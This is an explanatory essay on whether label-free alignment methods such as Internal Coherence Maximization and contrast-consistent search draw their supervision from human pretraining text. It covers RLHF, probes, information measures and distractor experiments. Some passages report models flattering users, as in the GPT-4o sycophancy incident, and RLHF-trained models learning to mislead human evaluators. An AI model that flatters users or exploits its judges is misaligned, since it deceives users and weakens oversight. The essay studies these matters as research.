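# Does pretraining on human text supply the supervision in unsupervised alignment?

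## Pretraining, labels and label-free methods

Developers usually build a large language model, a computer program that produces text, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Post-training has long depended on labels, which mark the right answer or the better response for individual examples. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also developed methods that steer a pretrained model towards truthful, correct or helpful output without human labels. On some tasks, these methods do as well as training on labels. One interpretation is that they still rely on human supervision, because the model had already learned human concepts and judgments from its pretraining text. Supervision here means any information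 from people about which outputs are right or wanted, of which labels are only one form.

A small example illustrates the terms. Two word problems have two proposed solutions each, and the task is to mark every solution right or wrong.

| Solution | Problem | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6 pencils. How many are left? | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 |
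| B | The same | 12 − 6 = 6; 3 × 6 = 18 | 18 |
| C | Tom reads 15 pages a day for 4 days from a 100-page book. How many pages remain? | 15 × 4 = 60; 100 − 60 = 40 | 40 |
| D | The same | 100 − 15 = 85; 85 − 4 = 81 | 81 |

A and C are right. The mistake in B and D is the choice of what to calculate, though the arithmetic is correct.

### Pretraining and base models

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, to make the token that came next more probable. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the target, the next token. If a web page contains "3 × 12 = 36" and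 the model gives "36" a low probability after "3 × 12 =", the loss there is large, and the next update raises that probability.

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that pages from the Common Crawl web archive make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. The largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and four of the smaller models trained on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning other models generated them. Describing pretraining data as "human-written" is therefore less accurate than it was a few years ago, though the models that generate synthetic text also learned from human text.

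A model at the end of pretraining is called a base model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses the term for a model that has had no fine-tuning on demonstrations, reinforcement learning or other post-training. A base model continues text. Given only Maya's problem, it may produce a solution or another word problem, because worksheets contain both.

The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which keeps the prediction objective but narrows the data. For *K2-Horizon*, this stage includes instruction following and records of models carrying out tasks, and even the earlier pretraining corpus contains some instruction-style data. The mid-training mixture in *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes the training portions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set,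 both formatted as instructions with responses. A model can therefore train on problems much like Maya's, with their solutions, before post-training begins.

### How labels enter afterwards

The standard method comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this difference, they hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

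1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights.
2. The contractors ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score predicting which response a person would prefer.
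3. The language model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody labelled these prompts, since the reward model stood in for the contractors.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

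For the marking task, a demonstration would be a teacher's worked answer to Maya's problem, and a comparison would be the teacher's judgment that A is better than B. The most direct label is a tick or a cross on each of the four solutions. A developer who wants an automatic marker collects a few thousand ticks and crosses on similar solutions and fine-tunes a base model to predict them.

### Why some researchers want to do without labels

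The simplest reason is that people cannot reliably judge work beyond their own ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reader could say with confidence whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Labellers can also give a correct answer a poor rating because they cannot follow it, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors.

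Models also learn the errors in their labels. Suppose a hurried teacher checks each line of arithmetic, finds no slip, and marks solution B correct. A model fine-tuned on many such labels learns to accept solutions whose individual lines check out, even when the solution is wrong. It is hard to tell from the literature how often labels are wrong in practice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of the major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between annotators.

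Reinforcement learning adds a further hazard because it searches for whatever earns a high score, including responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses. This happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to the combined effect of several changes and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

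The best-known laboratory evidence that models learn to exploit human feedback is weaker than its frequent citation implies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories, then had people check its answers under a time limit. With a general-purpose reward model, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training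 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the experimental settings, without human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The GPT-4o incident, which involved clicks from ordinary users rather than comparisons by hired annotators, is therefore firmer support for the concern about exploitation.

### Marking the four solutions with no labels

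When no teacher is available, the simplest option is zero-shot prompting, which means describing the task without giving examples. The developer shows the model a problem and a solution, ends the prompt with "I think this Claim is", and checks whether "True" or "False" gets the higher probability as the next token. This often fails with base models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tried it on solutions to GSM8K problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, and accuracy was about 48%, no better than chance.

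Few-shot prompting puts labeled examples in the prompt, such as A labeled "True" and B labeled "False", followed by a new case, C, for the model to label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, defined the method as one in which the model's weights stay fixed. The labels do not have to come from humans. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with random labels, prompts with correct labels, and a "bootstrapped" version in which the model's predictions from one round become the example labels for the next.

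Pseudo-labels are labels that a model produces itself and is then trained on. The difficulty is picking good ones. If solutions A and B give different answers to one question, and C and D give different answers to another, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four as correct or incorrect. Wen, Ankner and colleagues use the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. This leaves three permitted labelings for each pair, or 3 × 3 = 9 in all. The right labeling is among the nine, but so are the one that labels only B and D correct and the one that labels all four incorrect. Logical consistency alone doesn't determine which labeling is right, so the basis for choosing has to come from the pretrained model. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for labels that the model can predict from one another.

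Another approach examines the model's internal activity instead of its output. As a model processes solution A, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In the 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, the list has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from such a list. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the usual kind, the linear probe, which computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are values learned in training, and g turns the result into a prediction such as "right" or "wrong". Developers normally train probes on labelled examples, but some methods find W and b without labels.

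With 4,096 numbers per solution and only four solutions, a linear probe can fit almost any marking, including the one that ticks B and D, so its accuracy is meaningful only on examples outside its training set. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information when it produces an answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this limit among the standard criticisms of probing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats it for current interpretability work.

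### Performance gap recovered

Researchers usually compare a label-free method with a ceiling, which they get by training the same model on golden labels, the labels that a benchmark treats as correct. Golden labels are less authoritative than the name suggests, since a person or a model had to produce them too. To label the GSM8K solutions, Wen, Ankner and colleagues checked the final answers and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the intermediate steps with the benchmark's own.

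The share of the distance to the ceiling that a method covers is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Burns and colleagues devised the measure for experiments in which a small model labels data for a large one. Their baseline was the small model's accuracy, and their ceiling was the accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels. A value of 1 means the method reached the ceiling, and 0 means it did no better than the baseline.

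On the GSM8K solutions, zero-shot prompting scored about 48%, fine-tuning on labels from Internal Coherence Maximization scored 77.0%, and fine-tuning on golden labels scored 78.1%. Internal Coherence Maximization therefore recovered (77.0 − 48) / (78.1 − 48) = 29.0 / 30.1, or about 96%, of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels. This figure depends heavily on the baseline. Fine-tuning the same model on labels from GPT-4o scored 75.1%, and using that score as the baseline lowers the gap recovered to 1.9 / 3.0, or about 63%.

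The choice of ceiling also matters. On Alpaca, a dataset where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, zero-shot prompting scored about 50%, training on human labels 65.5% and the label-free method 68.0%. With training on human labels as the ceiling, the label-free method recovered 18.0 / 15.5, or 116%, of the gain over zero-shot prompting. A value above 100% means that training on these labels was not a true ceiling. Each training label came from a single annotator, while the test labels were a majority vote of four.

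### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Much of the disagreement about label-free methods arises because researchers use the word "unsupervised" for quite different situations.

A method is label-free in the weakest sense if nobody supplied labels for the task at hand. A commercial chat model that marks solutions A to D meets this condition as long as nobody has marked those solutions, or similar ones, for it. But the model may have been trained on many human labels for other purposes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 2 chat models were post-trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments.

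A stricter sense requires that no labels entered at any stage. The usual candidate is a base model fine-tuned on its own pseudo-labels, but whether it qualifies depends on its pretraining and mid-training data, which most companies do not disclose. Even if that data contained no labelled examples, such as marked schoolwork, a person still provided some guidance in the experiment by choosing the problems, wording the prompt to ask about truth, and writing the rule that two different answers cannot both be true. These choices are not labels, but each carries information about which outputs people want.

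The strongest sense of "unsupervised" excludes all human-made data. A program could invent sums at random and check the answers by calculation, or learn a game only by playing against itself. People would still write the rules, but they would supply no examples. A language model pretrained on human text cannot meet this standard, however it gets its labels afterwards.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a recent survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), ranks training methods on a ladder from L0, where people judge every training example, to L4, where tasks, feedback and model develop together and people set only goals and limits. RLHF covers L0 and L1, since people supply the comparisons and a reward model then reuses their judgment. A method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own earlier answers is at L2, "Reward beyond Human Evaluation". The ladder classifies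 only how learning continues once it is under way, and Yang and colleagues state that it does not record whether people originally created the models, data or tools. A method can therefore rank high on it and still draw on trillions of tokens of human writing. Burns and colleagues had already listed this reliance on human text as a limitation of their own experiments, because their pretraining data "implicitly contains supervision from humans".

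## The claim that human text supplies the missing supervision

The relocation claim is that label-free methods work because pretraining text already supplied the human supervision. It has three versions, which differ in what pretraining must supply.

1. The pretraining version: label-free methods need a model that has gone through pretraining, on data of any kind.
2. The human-data version: they need pretraining on data that people made. Synthetic text counts too if the model that generated it learned from human text.
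3. The applied-concept version: they need pretraining data in which people had already applied the very concept in question. For the concept of a correct solution, that could mean a teacher's crosses on homework, or a forum reply explaining that Maya should multiply before she subtracts.

The applied-concept version entails the human-data version, which entails the pretraining version. The reverse entailments don't hold, so a result can support the pretraining version without settling the other two.

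### Where the claim comes from

Collin Burns, later the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, drew the central distinction in December 2022. He and three colleagues had just introduced contrast-consistent search, a way of finding true statements from a model's activations without labels. Burns wrote that a pretrained model's output is unsupervised in the weak sense that nobody collected labels for the text, but not in the stronger sense he cared about. A model such as GPT-3 essentially predicts what people would say, and people are unreliable, so his method read the model's activations instead of its output.

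Reading activations does not by itself achieve the stronger sense. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in the models of the time corresponded, very roughly, to what a human would say is true. If he was right, a label-free probe on such a model still recovers human opinion. He expected that more capable models might also represent their own best estimate of the truth, though he worried that this knowledge might have no connection to language. One reader wanted to see the approach tried on Go-playing programs, which are not pretrained on true sentences, and Burns replied that he was already working on such a test.

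By 2025, Wen and colleagues were starting from a form of this idea. Their premise is that pretrained models already have rich representations of "important human concepts", including mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. If so, post-training only needs to elicit these concepts. They describe their method as working "without any supervision". That is true of labels, but they acknowledge in a forum post that the method still needs some human input.

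Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) apply the same algorithm to ethics in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asking whether base models have an "intrinsic" capability for moral reasoning that can surface without human supervision. The claim that human text supplies the supervision is especially plausible here. A model could in principle learn arithmetic from machine-generated sums, but it is hard to see where a base model would get moral verdicts except from text in which people gave them.

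The most explicit statement of the claim comes from computer vision. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that human supervision in label-free image learning is "not eliminated but displaced" into the choice of data and training objective. When a photographer centres a dog in the frame and a curator keeps the picture, both decisions shape what the model later treats as an object. Lao's evidence includes DINO, a family of image models that learn without labels. Their accuracy on a standard recognition test rose as developers added pictures of single objects and fell when they added more generic scenes. The training objective works best when each picture has one main subject, and pictures have one largely because of how people take and select them.

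Lao's notion of supervision is wider than any of the three versions above. It includes a researcher's decision to treat an image and its mirror image as equivalent, which is harmless for most objects but damaging for road signs. One objection is that every learning system has human supervision under this definition. Lao agrees that learning requires assumptions and concludes that researchers should disclose theirs. That is a reasonable rule for reporting, but no experiment could count against a claim this broad. The three versions above are narrower so that experiments can test them.

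### Why a need for pretraining proves little about people

Suppose an untrained network marks solutions A to D no better than chance, and a pretrained model marks all four correctly. The comparison supports the claim that pretraining supplies the supervision, but it does not show which features of the pretraining data mattered, because very different data could have produced the same result.

The model may have read marked homework, including solutions like B with the error circled. It may instead have read unmarked textbooks and worksheets, and learned from them how a story about pencils corresponds to a calculation. Or a program may have generated the entire training set by inserting random names and numbers into templates and computing the answers. The applied-concept version fits only the marked homework. The human-data version also fits the textbooks and worksheets, but the generated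 problems would contradict it. Comparing only a pretrained model with an untrained one cannot distinguish these cases.

Vision models can learn useful structure that does not come from human judgment. Lao cites models that learn to estimate depth from the geometry of a scene, and models that discover objects because separate things move independently. These models need data from cameras that people built, but the footage doesn't have to contain anyone's opinion about depth or objects. Language is a harder case because people wrote most of the text, but text also contains regularities that no author put there as a judgment. For example, a table of train times and distances reflects the arithmetic of speed whether or not anyone comments on it.

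### Counting in bits

The supervision that pretraining supplies can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty true/false items have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible labellings, so someone who knows nothing about the items needs 20 bits to identify the correct labelling.

Now suppose that a pretrained model, before it sees any labels, gives the right labelling a probability of 1/8. Three bits are then enough to identify it, because −log₂(1/8) = 3. The model's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, has supplied the other 17. For n items and a right labelling y*, the general formulas are:

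bits still needed = −log₂ P(y*)

bits supplied by the prior = n + log₂ P(y*)

A probability of 1/8 for the whole set requires only about 90% confidence in the right label for each item, if the items are independent and equally hard. A model that treats all labellings as equally likely supplies 0 bits, and the figure is negative if the model gives the right labelling a lower probability than blind guessing would.

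The same arithmetic applies to the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. If the 20 items are ten pairs of conflicting solutions, the rule leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 labellings. Choosing among them takes 15.8 bits, so the person who wrote the rule has supplied about 4 bits without labelling anything.

A large supply of bits does not guarantee that a label-free method will find the right labelling. If a model gives the right labelling a probability of 1/8 and gives 1/2 to another that sorts the solutions by writing style, a method that looks for the most probable labelling will choose the one based on style. This happens even though the prior supplied 17 of the 20 bits needed for correctness. Canavan and colleagues found that most label-free methods settle on the most salient feature in a dataset, regardless of what the prompt specifies. Burns had expected a capable model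 to have only a few truth-like features, and thought 1 to 3 bits would usually be enough to choose among them.

The calculation uses only the probability P(y*), so its result doesn't depend on how the model learned that probability. Models trained on marked homework, unmarked textbooks or generated problems could all assign 1/8 to the right labelling, and in each case the prior would supply 17 bits. The bits therefore measure only how much information pretraining supplied. To find out whether that information came from human judgment, an experimenter has to change the pretraining data and repeat the calculation.

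In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that its developers had already tuned on instructions. They trained only 13 new numbers, which adjust the existing weights through fixed random matrices. At 16 bits each, the numbers hold 208 bits. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Each right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so 7,500 problems with four attempts each, over three passes, could deliver up to 90,000 bits, far more than the update could hold.

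Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already have been in the weights, and that training changed only the style, for example by making answers longer. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same work the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K under a different evaluation set-up, which leaves much less to gain. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. One explanation they mention is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. An update of 208 bits doesn't show whether the model learned to solve word problems from textbooks or from near-copies of the benchmark.

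### The task-complexity measure

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, while later training mainly selects a format for using it. Its supporters point out, among other evidence, that a thousand examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant, and that sometimes a good prompt is enough. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts these findings on one scale by treating every way of adapting a model as a computer program and measuring the program's length.

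They use three quantities, where T is a task, δ is a target score and θ stands for a model's weights:

- C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.
- C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use the model.
- I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task.

In the example with 20 items, the corresponding figures are 20, 3 and 17 bits. Here, by contrast, a task covers a distribution of problems, so a program cannot succeed by storing a list of answers.

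No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in every case, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The model compresses the prompts and examples, so text that it predicts well takes up few bits. The length excludes standard software libraries.

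On GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On instruction following, the models reached their best scores with much longer programs, slightly over 10 million bits.

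The study also compared pretrained models with networks that had random weights. For Olmo3-7B, the best GSM8K score any program reached was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. This is strong evidence that adaptation on this task needs pretraining. But the comparison did not vary the content of the pretraining data, so it does not confirm either the human-data or the applied-concept version of the claim, or distinguish between them.

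Post-training made the same abilities much easier to reach. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to get its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included the training sets for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which could explain part of the effect.

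Every reported program length is only an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. Nobody knows how long a program would have to be to solve these tasks without a model, so I(T_δ; θ), the quantity closest to "what pretraining supplied", remains unmeasured. The programs in the study also draw on labelled training data, whereas Internal Coherence Maximization would be a program made up of a search procedure, a prompt, a consistency rule and unlabelled examples.

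Pretraining leakage occurs when the test task is present in the pretraining data, and these results weaken one argument that label-free methods are free of it. Wen and colleagues point out that their Llama base models scored close to chance when only prompted, which would be surprising if the benchmarks had been in the pretraining data. But a model can score badly when prompted and very well after an adjustment of 545 bytes, so a low initial score is poor evidence about what the pretraining data contained. Their other arguments, including that the data for their production assistant was not in the pretraining corpus, concern the test items. The same corpus could still contain many other statements that people had judged true or false.

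### What would count against each version

Testing the applied-concept version requires removing the relevant human judgments from the data and retraining. Researchers have done something similar for translation. Google's language model PaLM could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translation examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports that PaLM's pretraining data contained over 30 million translated sentence pairs, covering all 44 languages examined. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair.

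They then trained smaller models with the detected pairs removed. At 1 billion parameters, scores for translating high-resource languages into English fell by 7.4 BLEU points without examples in the prompt, and by 5.9 points with five examples. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was about 2 to 3 points in several conditions. The human translations clearly mattered, but they mattered less to the larger model. Some of the remaining ability may come from translations shorter than a sentence, which the search could not detect. The larger model may also have learned more from text in each language separately.

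If models learn a concept from people's use of it, concepts that people apply often should be easier to find in a model than those they apply rarely. Testing this takes less compute than retraining. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) investigates the related question of how pretraining data affects whether a model encodes a concept linearly, the form that a linear probe can read. A correlation with frequency would be weaker evidence than removing text and retraining, because common concepts differ from rare ones in many other ways.

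| Version | Expected result if it is true | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The method performs at chance on a network with random weights. | The method succeeds on such a network. |
| Human-data | The method fails on models that learned only from simulations, games or rule-based generators. | The method finds the concept in one of these models. |
| Applied-concept | The method fails once the pretraining data no longer contains people's uses of the concept. | The method still works after thorough removal of those uses. |

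Many results will fall between the last two columns, as the translation experiment did. A partial loss shows that the removed material helped, but not that the method needed it. To interpret such a loss, an experimenter also needs a control model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

An experiment can refute the claim that human data supplies the missing supervision only for the concept and method it tests. If a program learns chess entirely by playing against itself, and researchers then find human chess concepts in its activations without using labels, the claim is false for those concepts. It could still be true for other concepts, such as whether an English sentence is misleading, which depends on how people use and understand the language.

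## Contrast-consistent search: finding true statements from a model's internal activity

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free probe for truth, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They expected a model to represent truth internally even when its output is false, because truth helps to predict text. They thought they could find this representation by using logic, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and few other features in a model's activations seemed likely to follow that rule.

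### How the method works

CCS starts from a yes-no question, such as "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6 pencils. Are 30 left?" A program turns the question into a contrast pair, two texts x+ and x− that are identical except that x+ ends with "Yes" and x− with "No". The program then runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token, φ(x+) and φ(x−).

These two lists of numbers differ for two reasons. One text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the program subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts, μ+, from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts:

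φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+

φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−

A linear probe then computes p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that returned 0.5 for every text would satisfy it perfectly, so the confidence loss pushes the lower of the two probabilities towards 0. To answer the question, the probe averages its two estimates of "yes", which are p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). Here are four possible outputs for the pair about Maya's pencils:

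| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |

The first two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is "yes". That requires one more bit of information from outside the loss. Burns and colleagues got it from the test labels by scoring each probe under both labelings and reporting the higher accuracy.

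They also proposed a way to get the bit without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Maya has 30 pencils left" in one group and "Tom has 81 pages left" in the other. One of these statements must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is also false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. The method depends on the model handling "and" correctly.

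### Accuracy, and the labels behind it

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, inference from one sentence to another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They averaged over about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, accuracy in per cent was:

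| Model | Zero-shot prompting | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The prompting scores include a correction that forces the answers to split evenly between the two options. Without it, the mean was 62.8%. Compared with the corrected baseline, CCS closed 4.0 points of the 16.5-point gap to the probe trained on labels, or about 24%. T5 alone accounts for more than half of the average gain. Later methods did better. On the GSM8K solutions, Wen and colleagues measured 67.0% for CCS, ten points below Internal Coherence Maximization.

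Putting absurdly wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of prompting UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The drop may only reflect an unfamiliar format, since correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect and the other models mostly withstood the misleading text. The result is therefore not clear evidence that CCS recovers a model's knowledge when its output is wrong. Probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately, and sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to find a good direction.

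These results are more clearly unsupervised for some models than for others. Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on human-labelled examples of inference between sentences, so that the models could answer prompts at all. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on labelled question-answering data, including one of the ten test datasets. GPT-J was trained only on next-token prediction, and the method reached 61.7% on it. The one much better result without labelled training came from a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. On Amazon reviews, the method reached 93.7% with this model, while one way of reading answers from the model's output reached 71.6%.

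The test procedure also used the labels to choose the better of two scores, which guarantees at least 50% accuracy and often gives more. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, scored untrained linear probes with random values, which averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets. Burns replied that CCS reached about 95% in the same setting, which cuts the error rate to a fifth. He took the random probes' success as further evidence that accurate directions are easy to find.

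Burns and colleagues also used labels, less visibly, to choose examples. They balanced every dataset so that each answer was right equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a 2023 follow-up post, reports that CCS can fail when the training set is unbalanced. Normalisation is a likely reason. If one activation is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and "yes" is right for 90 of 100 questions, the average over the "Yes" texts is 0.8. Subtracting that average leaves the 90 true texts at only 0.2, so normalisation removes most of the signal as well as the difference between "Yes" and "No".

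### Why consistency does not pick out truth

The argument for CCS was that truth obeys the consistency rule and few other features do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes/no feature of the questions can obey the rule equally well.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be "the question mentions pencils", or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q). Then:

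consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0

probability of "yes" = ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are exactly those of h. Twenty questions give 40 texts, which have 2⁴⁰ possible labellings. The consistency rule cuts these to 2²⁰, because the label of each "Yes" text fixes the label of its partner. There are also 2²⁰ ways to answer 20 questions, so the rule excludes no set of answers. The 20 bits it supplies are only about how the texts pair up. The rule in Internal Coherence Maximization is slightly more informative, since it excludes some sets of answers.

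Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers them. They take any probe and flip its answers on any chosen set of questions by replacing p(x+) with 1 − p(x+) and p(x−) with 1 − p(x−). The consistency loss stays the same because the quantity inside the square only changes sign. The confidence loss also stays the same once they correct the original formula to treat outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Every possible set of answers can therefore have the same loss as the correct set.

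These theorems rule out the original explanation for the method's success, but they don't show whether a linear probe can represent a given feature or whether training would find it. A linear probe cannot read every coin-toss feature from a model's activations on new questions, because the activations don't encode most such features. If CCS finds truth, something about the activations, the prompt or the training procedure must favour truth over the other features with equally low loss.

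### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to find out which features CCS training favours. They trained probes on Chinchilla (a 70-billion-parameter model), T5, and a version of T5 fine-tuned on instructions, using 50 random starting points in each condition.

The task in the first experiment was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The label-free methods did this well on unmodified prompts for Chinchilla. When half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. A substantial number of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

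A plain detector for the word "Banana" could not have done this with a low loss. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so the detector would score them the same and violate the consistency rule. The low-loss probe described by the theorem has to respond to the combination of the label and the final word, scoring high for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. A sentiment probe similarly has to respond to the combination of the label and the review's content. Normalisation removes the average effect of the label word but leaves both kinds of combination in place.

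The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then stated a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and the review itself had little effect on their output. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and the main comparison used five mentions for it.

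In a third version, Alice never stated an opinion on the text itself. Instead, the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but they remained accurate on other topics. Two simpler label-free methods kept high accuracy, so the implicit opinion was a weaker distraction than the explicit one.

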